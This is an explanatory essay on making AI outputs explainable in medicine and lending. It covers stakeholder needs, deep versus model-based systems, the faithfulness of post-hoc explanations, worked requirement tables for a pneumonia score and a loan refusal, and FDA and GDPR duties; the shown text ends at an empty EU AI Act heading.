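# Explaining AI outputs in high-stakes work: what deep networks and model-based systems can offer

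## Passing an AI system's output on to a patient or client

Explainable AI is the field of research that studies how to give people reasons for what an AI system produces. Much of its importance comes from professional work. An AI system might give a doctor a risk score or a reading of a scan, a loan officer a recommendation to refuse credit, or a lawyer a draft memo. These professionals must decide whether to pass the result on to a patient or client, and must answer for it afterwards, even though they didn't produce it themselves.

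Passing AI output on to patients and clients is now common. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of physicians reported using AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Most of that use is reading and paperwork. For example, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, while 17% used it to assist diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, on OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are least able to notice a wrong answer. In business lending, AI tools now score borrowers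 and draft loan memos before bankers see the request, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

Courts have held lawyers responsible for false AI output in their filings. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had violated rules of professional conduct over a brief citing legal authorities that an AI tool had fabricated. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal over police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, one of a growing number of such sanctions according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction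 appeal*. These lawyers needed to look up the authorities and read the record, and an account of how the language model produced its words would not have saved them. How useful an explanation is depends on who needs it and what that person has to do next.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) attributes the long disagreement over the word "explainable" to its use by several communities, each with its own purpose. The paper's main contrast is between developers, who want to verify how the system is working, correctly or otherwise, so that they can find faults, and users, who want assurance that they can trust the outputs.

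Developers and users have wanted explanations for different reasons since the field began. *Asking 'Why' in AI* (Preece, 2018) describes this split in the case of MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s that could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion. Developers wanted the chain to debug the rules and users wanted it to judge the conclusion, but it served neither purpose well. The hard bugs came from unexpected interactions among rules, which the chain did little to expose. Preece and colleagues note that users found the traces of such programs largely unintelligible, because human experts did not recognise the machine's way of reasoning as anything like their own.

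Preece and colleagues, borrowing from software engineering, say that developers ask whether they have built the system right, while users ask whether it is the right system. They admit that this overgeneralises, and it does, because a user can also ask a developer's question, as when a doctor suspects that a patient's risk score rests on a miscoded lab value.

Their category of "users" is also too broad for this subject. In their example of an insurance company, it includes the employee who runs the tool, the director and the clients, but the person who passes an output on and the person who receives it want different things. Here, "end user" means the professional who receives the output and decides whether to act on it or pass it on, and "affected person" means the patient, client or applicant it concerns.

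Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, divide the parties more finely, into six roles, and work through some cases. In the loan case, the applicant may want to challenge the decision or know what to change to get a lower risk score. The lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system too well will game it. In the medical case, the researchers could not settle who the decision-maker was. The doctor picks treatment options with the system's advice, and a professional body would hold the doctor responsible, but the patient makes the final decision on treatment. A doctor in that position needs to be confident in the output and also to give the patient grounds for confidence in it.

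Developers seem to count on clinicians to explain AI outputs to patients. *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* reports that developers of such clinical tools regard clinicians as gatekeepers who must both evaluate an output and convey its rationale to patients. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that a design that serves the clinician can leave the patient with little or no understanding of how the decision was made. An explanation meant to be passed on therefore has to serve both the clinician and the patient, and it has to stay accurate and clear when the clinician retells it.

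People affected by an AI system's output often ask first for quite modest information. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 72% of US adults called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a panel of health professionals, patients and software developers. Of 29 respondents, 13 had never encountered the idea of AI transparency, though 25 rated it important or very important. As signs of transparency, they most often named the sources behind an output, disclosure that AI was involved, the kind of data behind the output and whether a human had reviewed it. None of these explains the system's inner workings. People need more information to contest a decision, and the law sometimes requires that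 they get it. From 1 January, banks in Colorado will have to show customers the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct errors, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

Regulators and auditors want to examine a system's behaviour across many cases. Financial firms must also audit their own models. To do this, they would like to make small changes to the inputs and look for unexpectedly large changes in the output, which can indicate an unstable model.

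*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) recorded that wish in interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations about how explanations were used and who received them. The recipients were mostly engineers, who used them to debug their own models. Loan officers and content moderators received some, but the people affected by the models rarely did. The sample leaned towards members of one non-profit, the Partnership on AI, and the interviews are old for this field, but the pattern has not obviously changed. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommenders, still cites debugging and model development as engineers' main uses for explanation tools. Much of the explanation technology offered to doctors and lenders therefore began as a way to help engineers with their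 models.

### Deep networks, model-based systems and interpretable models

A deep network is a model of many layers of learned numerical weights, none of which its designers gave a meaning. Take a simple one that classifies chest X-rays. Each unit in the first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, x₁ to xₙ, and computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where training has set the weights w and the constant b. The next layer does the same with the values of h, and so on, until the last layer yields a number such as 0.83 for pneumonia. Anyone who has the weights can repeat this arithmetic exactly. The trouble is that no step in it need correspond to anything a radiologist would name. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list what makes such models hard to follow: their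 size, the way they spread information over many units, and interactions among inputs, so that what one input contributes depends on the others. Preece thinks a set of weights "unlikely to be informative to anyone", developers included.

A model-based system computes its answers from an explicit description of its subject, such as rules, causes, probabilities or the parts of a device. The name is awkward, because engineers call any learned program a "model", deep networks among them. "Model-based" here always means reasoning from an explicit description of the subject. A very small system of this kind might contain three statements about a disease: 1% of a clinic's patients have it, the test is positive for 90% of those who have it, and the test is also positive for 9% of those who do not. Given a positive test, the system applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability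 in the light of evidence:

P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09.

The doctor can explain to the patient that a positive test leaves only a 9% chance of disease because the disease is rare and false positives outnumber true ones by about ten to one. The doctor can also dispute a premise, such as the assumed rate of disease. If this patient belongs to a group in which 20% have the disease, the same formula gives 71%.

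An interpretable model, whether learned or hand-built, is small and regular enough for a person to follow the whole calculation behind an output. Short decision trees and simple weighted sums are the usual examples. A lender might add 3 points for each missed payment in the past year and 2 points if debts exceed 40% of income, and refuse anyone who scores 7 or more. An applicant with two missed payments and debts above 40% of income scores 8 and is refused. With only one missed payment, the same applicant would score 5 and get the loan.

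A system can be interpretable without being model-based. The lender's score, for example, doesn't describe how people come to default, and a statistician may have just fitted the points to old loans. A model-based system with ten thousand rules is hard to interpret even though every rule is explicit, because it is far too big for anyone to follow as a whole.

### Why a description of the subject helps

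The case for model-based systems in high-stakes work rests largely on the distinction between model-based and function-based AI that Darwiche drew in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017). The function-based approach fits a function to pairs of inputs and outputs, mainly using neural networks. Darwiche gives the example of a device in which someone blows air into a balloon and the balloon raises a lever. With enough recorded pairs of air volume X and lever position Y, a fitted function Y = f(X) will predict the lever's position well. But the function does not represent the balloon, so it cannot explain why the lever does not rise in proportion to the air, or what would happen if somebody pinched the balloon. Darwiche also takes a comparison from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, between a map and a list of left and right turns. Either will get a driver to the destination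 if the roads are open, but if one is closed, only the map can be used to find another route.

Darwiche applies this to medicine. If a system recommended surgery, the patient and the physician "would need to know why", and people can answer such questions with models but not with functions.

Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, draws a closely related distinction between learners and solvers. A learner slowly derives a function f from data or experience, then applies it quickly. A solver needs no training. It takes a description of a problem and computes f(x) afresh for each input x. Geffner compares two programs that play Atari video games about equally well. DQN, a deep network, needs a great deal of training but then reacts at once, while IW(1), a planner, needs no training but has to search before each move, for half a second in one version. Geffner,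 too, holds that explanation and accountability require models, because people build explanations out of models.

Both arguments are good, but they treat two questions as one. A patient who asks "why?" may want to know why the system gave this output, or why the output should be true of them. The lender's points score answers the first question completely and the second hardly at all. The little disease model answers both, provided its three percentages are right. Without further analysis, a deep network answers neither. The balloon example shows that a fitted function lacks the mechanism of the thing it predicts, but it doesn't rule out finding which inputs drove a particular output, so "functions cannot" is a stronger claim than the example supports.

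The two families also overlap. Darwiche notes that people can learn the numbers in a model, or even its structure, from data. Geffner concedes that planners guide their search with estimates from a simplified problem that doesn't resemble the real world, so solvers are partly opaque too. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, combined a network with a search procedure. Darwiche's doubts about how far function-fitting would reach have held up less well than the point about explanation. Crook and colleagues credit sheer scale with teaching language models the structure of natural language, which decades of work with hand-built features had failed to do.

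### Explanations read off the computation and explanations made afterwards

After MYCIN gave a conclusion, a user could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it and numbers expressing how certain each step was. Those rules were at least part of the computation itself. The trace never included other parts of MYCIN, such as the code that drew up lists of drugs, so the user saw only what the designers had written as rules.

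A deep network has no such trace to print, so its users depend on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has computed its output. LIME, a well-known example, builds a simple approximation of the model around a single input and marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output. Preece and colleagues show the result for a traffic camera photograph, with red patches over the regions that counted most towards the label "congested".

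If the red falls on a queue of cars, the explanation is plausible, meaning that it sounds right to a person. Looking at the picture can't show whether the explanation is also faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the output. The difference matters most when the true reason is a bad one. Crook and colleagues relay a concern raised by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. She worries that a model with a racial bias might deny someone treatment, and that an unfaithful explanation might hide the bias. A doctor who repeated that explanation would unknowingly mislead the patient.

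Explanations also tend to be selected for plausibility. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated their own experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation, and that some had experts vet explanations before users saw them. Vetting catches nonsense, but it also filters out any explanation that faithfully reports a strange reason, the kind end users most need to hear about. Preece and colleagues see the same hazard in readers, who tend to find confirmation in a convincing picture unless it comes with contrasting cases. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) warns that plausible-seeming explanations could mislead users about how effective a system is.

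None of this makes post-hoc explanations unfaithful by definition, as Crook and colleagues argue against Rudin. Some methods that draw on a network's internals have passed at least basic tests. "Post-hoc" describes only how someone obtained an explanation, so its faithfulness still has to be checked. Even a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. If the disease model above had the wrong prevalence, its explanation would accurately show how it reached an incorrect probability. Only validation, which means measuring how often a system is right on cases it was not built from, shows how reliable its answers are. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of the physicians said that validation of safety and efficacy was important to adopting AI.

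Preece and colleagues sketch what an explanation must supply before a professional may pass an AI system's output on. They illustrate three layers of explanation with a wildlife camera whose software labels a photograph "gorilla". The first layer is a map of the influential pixels, which ties the explanation to the system's internal state. The second adds notes showing that those pixels depict features that distinguish a gorilla. The third uses contrasting examples to show that the software does not put the same label on photographs of people. The researchers did not test the scheme on users, whom they describe as barely represented in the research literature. The third layer covers how the system behaves in other cases, which a doctor or lender will often need to know too.

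The first step is to write down what the explanation must let the professional do and find out what the law requires. The next steps are to choose a system, produce the explanation, check it against the system's computation, and test it with the people who will rely on it. Some outputs still can't be fully explained, and people disagree about whether good validation is enough to justify passing them on.

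## Writing down what the explanation must let the user do

A hospital or lender that wants an explainable system has to specify it precisely enough that a supplier can build it and somebody can check the result. "The system must be explainable" is too vague for either, and engineers find it hard to do better. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), which draws on work at Daimler Truck, participants tried structured sentences and two kinds of diagram, but struggled with all three to turn people's needs into testable specifications.

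*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) offers a template with three blanks: who needs the explanation, in what context, and what it has to explain. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, add the form of the explanation, its level of detail and the criteria for accepting it. For a professional, the context consists of the decision at hand, the time available and what the professional already knows. The writer should then state what that person must be able to do after reading the explanation, because a tester can observe whether they can do it. The EU AI Act does not provide a list of these tasks. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The EU AI Act, Stakeholder Needs, and Explainable AI* that the Act mostly puts duties on the organisations that supply and deploy AI systems and contains little about what end users need.

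Here is a badly written requirement of a familiar kind:

> The system shall give clinicians clear and transparent explanations so that they can trust its predictions.

It leaves out the decision and the time limit, and no supplier could ever fail it. "Trust" is also the wrong goal, since an explanation that talked doctors into accepting wrong predictions would satisfy the requirement perfectly. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2023), in *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems*, set a better one: clinicians should accept a recommendation when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A repaired requirement, for a pneumonia risk score, might read:

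> An emergency doctor with two minutes and no training in machine learning can check the measurements behind the score. In a test, 40 such doctors spot a planted wrong measurement in at least 90% of the cases that contain one, and question a correct measurement in at most 10% of the other cases.

The requirement needs both percentages, because a doctor who queried everything would catch every error. It also needs a reasonable number of doctors, because even if 18 out of 20 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%.

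### What clinicians have asked for

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians, 85 of whom had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing. The other 61 came from Stanford's medical faculty and the surrounding community. The physicians used a scale from −2 to +2 to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do. Explaining its decisions to physicians rated highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

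That contrast is weaker than it looks. The statement about diagnosis required perfection, so physicians could rate it low and still care about accuracy. Nearly half of them also reported no experience with computers, and many must have been rating something they had never used.

Clinicians with a concrete alert in front of them give accuracy more weight. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that predicts deterioration. Six of them put accurate predictions ahead of accurate explanations. When the interviewers showed participants two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same correct alert, the discrepancy did not much bother them. Most saw an alert as a prompt to go and review the patient, which probably explains their tolerance. The finding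 is less applicable where users can't check a prediction so quickly. A loan officer looking at a predicted default, for example, depends more on the stated reasons.

Many clinicians want an explanation mainly when the output differs from their own judgement. Rahman and colleagues report this of senior staff. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, found it among 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina, though their only example is one participant who would open the explanation only if the predicted risk didn't match their own feeling about the patient. A rapid review, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, cites two more studies in which explanations mattered more when the AI output differed from the clinician's view. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, nine of 20 clinicians said that a rationale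 would give them more confidence, especially in an unfamiliar suggestion. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 201 of the 222 patients who answered wanted physicians to explain any departure from the AI result.

These are mostly small interview studies, but their findings agree. The habit they describe is dangerous when the doctor and the system make the same mistake, because then nobody opens the explanation. A warning about an outdated measurement or an unusual patient therefore has to appear beside the output, where the doctor sees it without clicking.

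Asking people what explanations they want is a poor substitute for testing what an explanation lets them do. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality" in which people who are asked whether they want an explanation tend to say yes because the drawbacks don't occur to them. People can also prefer an explanation they don't fully understand. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart-care professionals three explanations of one prediction. Twelve ranked a feature attribution called SHAP first, above a counterfactual explanation and a set of rules. Yet seven of the 15 showed some confusion over it, and one said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. The ten radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* became more willing to adopt a simulated cancer-staging system when it came with any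 of three kinds of explanation, but that doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong stage.

### Six abilities to choose from

The simplest task for the user is checking that the inputs are right, which requires a readable list of them but no insight into the model. In the prototype that Wu and colleagues tested, the time axis numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, and participants could not tell when the data were from. One asked when staff had recorded a patient's injection drug use, since they may not update such information at every visit. Participants in Haas and colleagues' study wanted normal ranges next to the lab values. A better screen would remove some of these needs. According to Obaidi and colleagues, one proper way to meet an explainability requirement is to change the system so that nobody needs the explanation.

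A professional may also need to compare the system's reasons with their own knowledge. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Both groups thought that radiologists need to know why the system flagged a spot on a chest X-ray, but don't need an explanation of the algorithm. The list of reasons should be short. Jia and colleagues cite research in which radiologists based their decisions on two to six cues and pathologists on one to four, and other research in which irrelevant information made experts' decisions worse. However, single values may be the wrong kind of reason to list. Clinicians in both the Australian and the German interviews wanted to see trends, because a steep rise can matter more than the latest reading.

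Users find it harder to notice when a case is unlike those the system's builders used, and an explanation of the single output rarely helps. A feature attribution divides up a pregnant patient's score in the same way even if the training data contained no pregnant patients. The user needs to know what the data covered and where the system tends to fail. Radiologists in the Thai study, who had used such systems daily for about four years, had learned the systems' weaknesses from experience, but a new user has to learn them from the screen or from user training. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, 68% of the Geneva panel rated documentation of the training data as essential, the same share as for the factors behind an output and for the model's confidence.

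To judge how uncertain an output is, the user needs more than a probability. A 2.5% risk of death could be based on one death among 40 similar patients or on 100 deaths among 4,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 13% with 40 patients and from 2% to 3% with 4,000. A doctor might reasonably send the patient home if the estimate came from 4,000 patients but hesitate if it came from 40, although the screen shows 2.5% in both cases. Six of the 14 clinicians in the Australian study asked for some sign of the system's certainty or possible bias.

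The professional usually has to explain the decision to the affected person in ordinary words. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says a patient needs to know what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes the options. The review adds that the patient should be able to distinguish the algorithm's estimate from the clinician's recommendation.

*Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hospital that uses a neural network to find tumours on scans. The doctor first explains four things to the patient face to face: the rationale for the result, its impact, who is responsible for it, and the system's safety and performance. Details of the data and of fairness follow on paper, by email or in an app. To explain the rationale, the doctors can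 show the patient the scan with the suspicious area highlighted, and they say how confident they are in the result, given the other clinical evidence. The example is useful because it covers a broad range of topics, most of which have nothing to do with the network's inner workings. But it includes no check on whether the patient understood, and the highlighting shows where the network found something without showing why that area looked like cancer.

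Last, the user must be able to say what would change the result. One clinician in the HIV study wanted "something to intervene on" rather than another risk figure. If homelessness made up 15 points of a patient's 67% risk of treatment failure, this clinician would ask a social worker to look for housing. But the 15 points only describe how the model calculated the risk, and finding the patient a home might lower the real risk by much more or much less. Haas and colleagues give a similar warning about using counterfactual explanations to choose treatment. The problem is smaller in lending because the lender's own rule decides the outcome, so the applicant gets the loan if paying off a debt changes the score enough.

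### Explaining one output or the whole system

Some of these abilities require an account of one output and others an account of the whole system. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, Ward writes that end users need explanations of individual decisions, while developers mostly need to understand the whole model. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), also from York, adds timing and purpose. A doctor deciding whether to act on a prediction needs an explanation of that prediction at that moment. A person who wants to challenge a decision needs one afterwards, and a regulator needs an account of the whole model before anyone uses it. This is a good starting point, but it is too narrow for end users. A doctor can't recognise an unusual case from an account of one output, so they also need at least a summary of where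 the system works and where it doesn't.

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, sort explanations by what they contain, along three dimensions:

- Source is where the explanation comes from. Sheh and Monteath call an explanation read off the computation introspective, and one made afterwards a post-hoc rationalisation.
- Depth is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers the inputs, either just naming those that counted or also showing how they counted. A model explanation also covers how the training data and background knowledge produced the model.
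- Scope is how many cases the explanation covers. A justification concerns a particular decision or group of decisions. A teaching explanation helps the user predict other cases, for instance by showing how far an input would have to move to change the answer.

The scheme helps show what a given product lacks. A map of influential pixels identifies inputs and justifies one output, so it can't show a user what would change the result or whether the training data included patients like the current one. Sheh and Monteath think a service robot can give whichever explanation its user finds easiest to accept, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour, but they want introspective explanations with model depth for accident investigations and legal compliance.

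Sheh and Monteath also point out that users may be unable to tell an introspective explanation from a rationalisation. Tests on readers therefore can't establish faithfulness, so at least one requirement has to be checked against the system's own computation. An introspective explanation can also be unintelligible. Their example is a decision tree that has to learn the simple boundary y = x. Since each branch can only compare one input with a fixed number, the tree breaks the diagonal line into many small steps, and a person learns no more from the resulting rules than from a network's weights.

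### Sending a pneumonia patient home

Suppose an emergency department wants a system that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of dying within 30 days. Doctors will consider sending a patient home if the risk is below 3%. The doctor has about two minutes and has examined the patient, but doesn't know how the system works. The example and its pass marks are invented. A real hospital would set the pass marks by the harm each kind of failure could do.

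| The doctor must be able to | The system provides | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Check the inputs | Every measurement used, with its time and normal range | Doctors spot a planted wrong value in 90% of cases that contain one, and query a correct value in at most 10% of the others |
| Compare the reasons with their own | The two to four findings that moved the score most, and in which direction | 90% of doctors can name them with the screen hidden. In 95% of 500 past cases, replacing a listed finding with an average value moves the score back |
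| Notice an unusual patient | A warning beside the score for kinds of patient missing from the training data | The warning appears for 95% of such patients and at most 5% of others. 90% of doctors who see it set the score aside |
| See the uncertainty | The risk as a number in 100, with its range | 90% of doctors can say whether the range crosses 3 in 100 |
| Tell the patient why | A short summary in plain words, which the doctor can edit | 80% of patients can say afterwards why they are going home and who made the decision |
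| Say what would change the result | The smallest worsening in one measurement that would take the risk past 3% | 90% of doctors can name it, and at most 5% mistake it for advice on treatment |

Most of the planted errors should make the score too low, because clinicians may send a sick patient home if the score is falsely low. A good candidate is an oxygen reading taken while the patient was breathing extra oxygen. The last line mentions treatment because giving oxygen would improve the reading and lower the score without treating the pneumonia.

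Doctors could pass every test in the table even if the score were wrong, so the hospital needs a separate requirement for accuracy, which it can check by validating the score on its own patients. It would also want to know whether doctors make better decisions with the explanation than with the score alone.

### Refusing a loan

The applicant described earlier scored 8 points: 3 for each of two missed payments and 2 for debts above 40% of income. The lender refuses anyone with 7 or more. The applicant is the main reader of the explanation and knows their own finances well but not the lender's rules. They have days to decide whether to correct a record, ask for a review, or change something and apply again. The loan officer has perhaps five minutes to decide whether to let the refusal stand. The pass marks are again invented.

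| Reader | Must be able to | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Find a wrong entry in the data | 90% of test readers find a planted error, and at most 10% query a correct entry |
| Applicant | Give the main reasons for the refusal | 80% can state them in their own words. Recalculating the score confirms the reasons in all of 500 sampled letters |
| Applicant | Say what would change the result | Rerunning the application with the stated change produces an approval in all of 500 sampled letters |
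| Applicant | Ask a person to review the decision | 95% can say whom to contact and by what date |
| Loan officer | Notice an unusual applicant | A warning appears for 95% of applicants with less than a year of payment records, and for at most 5% of others |
| Loan officer | See how close the decision was | 90% can say whether correcting one entry would reverse it |

The third line requires a perfect record because the lender controls the rule, and a false statement could lead someone to pay off debts and still be refused. The change must also be one the applicant can make. An applicant with one fewer missed payment would be approved, but nobody can undo a missed payment, so telling them this helps only if the lender recorded one by mistake. Paying debts down to 40% of income would bring the score to 6, which is enough for approval. The letter should include a date until which the lender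 will honour that, in case it revises the rule.

The review line reflects a finding from the Geneva card-sorting exercise, where 84% of participants rated the ability to request human review of an automated decision as essential, more than for any other item. The warning for the loan officer covers a weakness of the rule, which gives a newcomer with no payment history no points for missed payments, just like someone who has paid on time for years. The table has no line on how likely the applicant was to default, because the people a lender refuses never get the chance to repay, so it has little evidence about that.

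An applicant may still ask why they should lose 3 points for a missed payment. McDermid and colleagues observe that explanation methods show how a model reached its output but don't give good reasons for relying on it. Those reasons have to come from the people who chose the data and the rule. Before it sends the first letter, the lender should name someone who can answer the applicant's question.

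## Finding out what the law requires

The law sets some requirements before a hospital or lender writes its own. The laws covered here create specific duties rather than a general right to an explanation of AI output. Some duties fall on the company that makes the software, others on the organisation that uses it or the professional who relies on it. Most can be met with a deep network, because they mainly concern data, testing and human responsibility. The duties under US credit law and EU data protection law are harder to meet, because an organisation must give the reasons that actually produced the decision.

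### Decision-support software in US medicine

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and the legal definition of a device is wide enough to cover software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. In 2016 Congress took some of that software out of the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. A program escapes device regulation if its intended use meets all four of these criteria:

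1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

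The fourth criterion amounts to a duty to explain, which the maker owes to the clinician. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, recommends that the maker provide:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be
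- a plain description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their own patients
- for each patient, the relevant facts and the gaps in them, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

The guidance adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. It advises makers to put the information that matters most to the decision first, and says some makers may need to test the design with users.

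The four criteria are law, but this list comes from guidance, which only describes how the agency currently interprets those criteria. The list is not binding, so a maker can satisfy the fourth criterion in some other way.

The FDA illustrates the standard with hypothetical programs. One reads a patient's record, including the findings of the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and states its purpose, intended users and patients. It still fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell which information it takes from the record, has no breakdown of the training cases by site, breast density or ethnicity, and can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another program meets the criterion. It uses age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease.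 It shows the doctor both inputs, compares the patient's figures with those of similar people in its database, and points out problems such as days with no step count.

A deep network that works from lab results and medical records could pass too. The guidance mentions machine learning as one possible approach, and the maker must provide the same background information however complex or secret the software is. Describing the training data and validation is no harder for a deep network than for other learned models. Listing the influential variables is harder, because the maker needs a post-hoc explanation to identify them. The agency sets no test for whether such a list is faithful, so a plausible but wrong one might pass. The maker of a program that matches patients to a treatment guideline has an easier task, because the program can print the criteria the patient met.

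Software that analyses images fails the first criterion, however well its output is explained. A deep network that reads chest X-rays is therefore a device, and so is a simple formula that measures a nodule on a scan. The criterion depends on the type of input, and the distinction is sometimes fine. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. Software can use a radiologist's written findings and still meet the first criterion, but not if it analyses the image itself.

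Software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its recommendation. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion too readily, which it says increases in urgent situations. A program can be exempt from regulation if it estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few ordinary measurements, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The pneumonia score described earlier, which an emergency doctor has two minutes to read, would probably count as a device even if doctors passed every test of its explanations. The deterioration alerts that Rahman and colleagues studied in Australian intensive care closely resemble another of the FDA's examples of a device, a program that monitors hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings.

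Software that fails a criterion is regulated as a device rather than banned. Its maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it, though the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules for some lower-risk functions. Many hospital products, including those that read scans, will take this route, and their makers will have to satisfy the regulator that the products are safe and effective. In effect, US law lets a maker choose between enabling clinicians to check the software's recommendations and having the regulator oversee the software. Makers of software that advises patients directly do not have this choice. The third criterion covers only recommendations to professionals, so such software is always a device if it meets the general definition.

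### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data, must provide this information. The leading case on what the controller must say is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU's highest court decided on 27 February 2025.

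An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the customer's credit standing was too low. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in such assessments. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic of its assessment, or at least sufficient reasons why it could not. When the customer tried to enforce that decision, the enforcing court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

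According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The explanation must be good enough for the customer to understand the decision and challenge it. One suitable method is a counterfactual explanation, which describes the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

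Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible to the person who receives it. A lender therefore could not comply by publishing a network's weights. The same requirement applies to an interpretable model. The lender's points rule would satisfy the Court if a letter explained it in plain words with the applicant's own figures, but probably not if the lender sent only the program code.

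The counterfactual part is fairly easy to produce for a deep network. The lender changes one entry in the application, such as the amount of debt, runs the network again and sees whether the answer changes. The result is true of the network for that one change, whatever happens inside it. It is harder to say which data the network used and how, because a post-hoc explanation may be unfaithful and so fail to describe the principles actually applied. The Court set no standard for measuring how well an explanation matches those principles, so national courts and data protection authorities will have to decide how close the match must be.

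Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse an explanation just by claiming trade secrecy either. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's protected data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake. A lender that buys scores from a supplier would do well to secure access to this information in the contract.

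This right mainly concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A doctor who weighs a risk score against their own examination is making the decision themselves, so the patient will usually have no claim under this rule. But putting a person at the end of the process doesn't always exempt an organisation. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to a review by the law firm White & Case.

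### The EU AI Act

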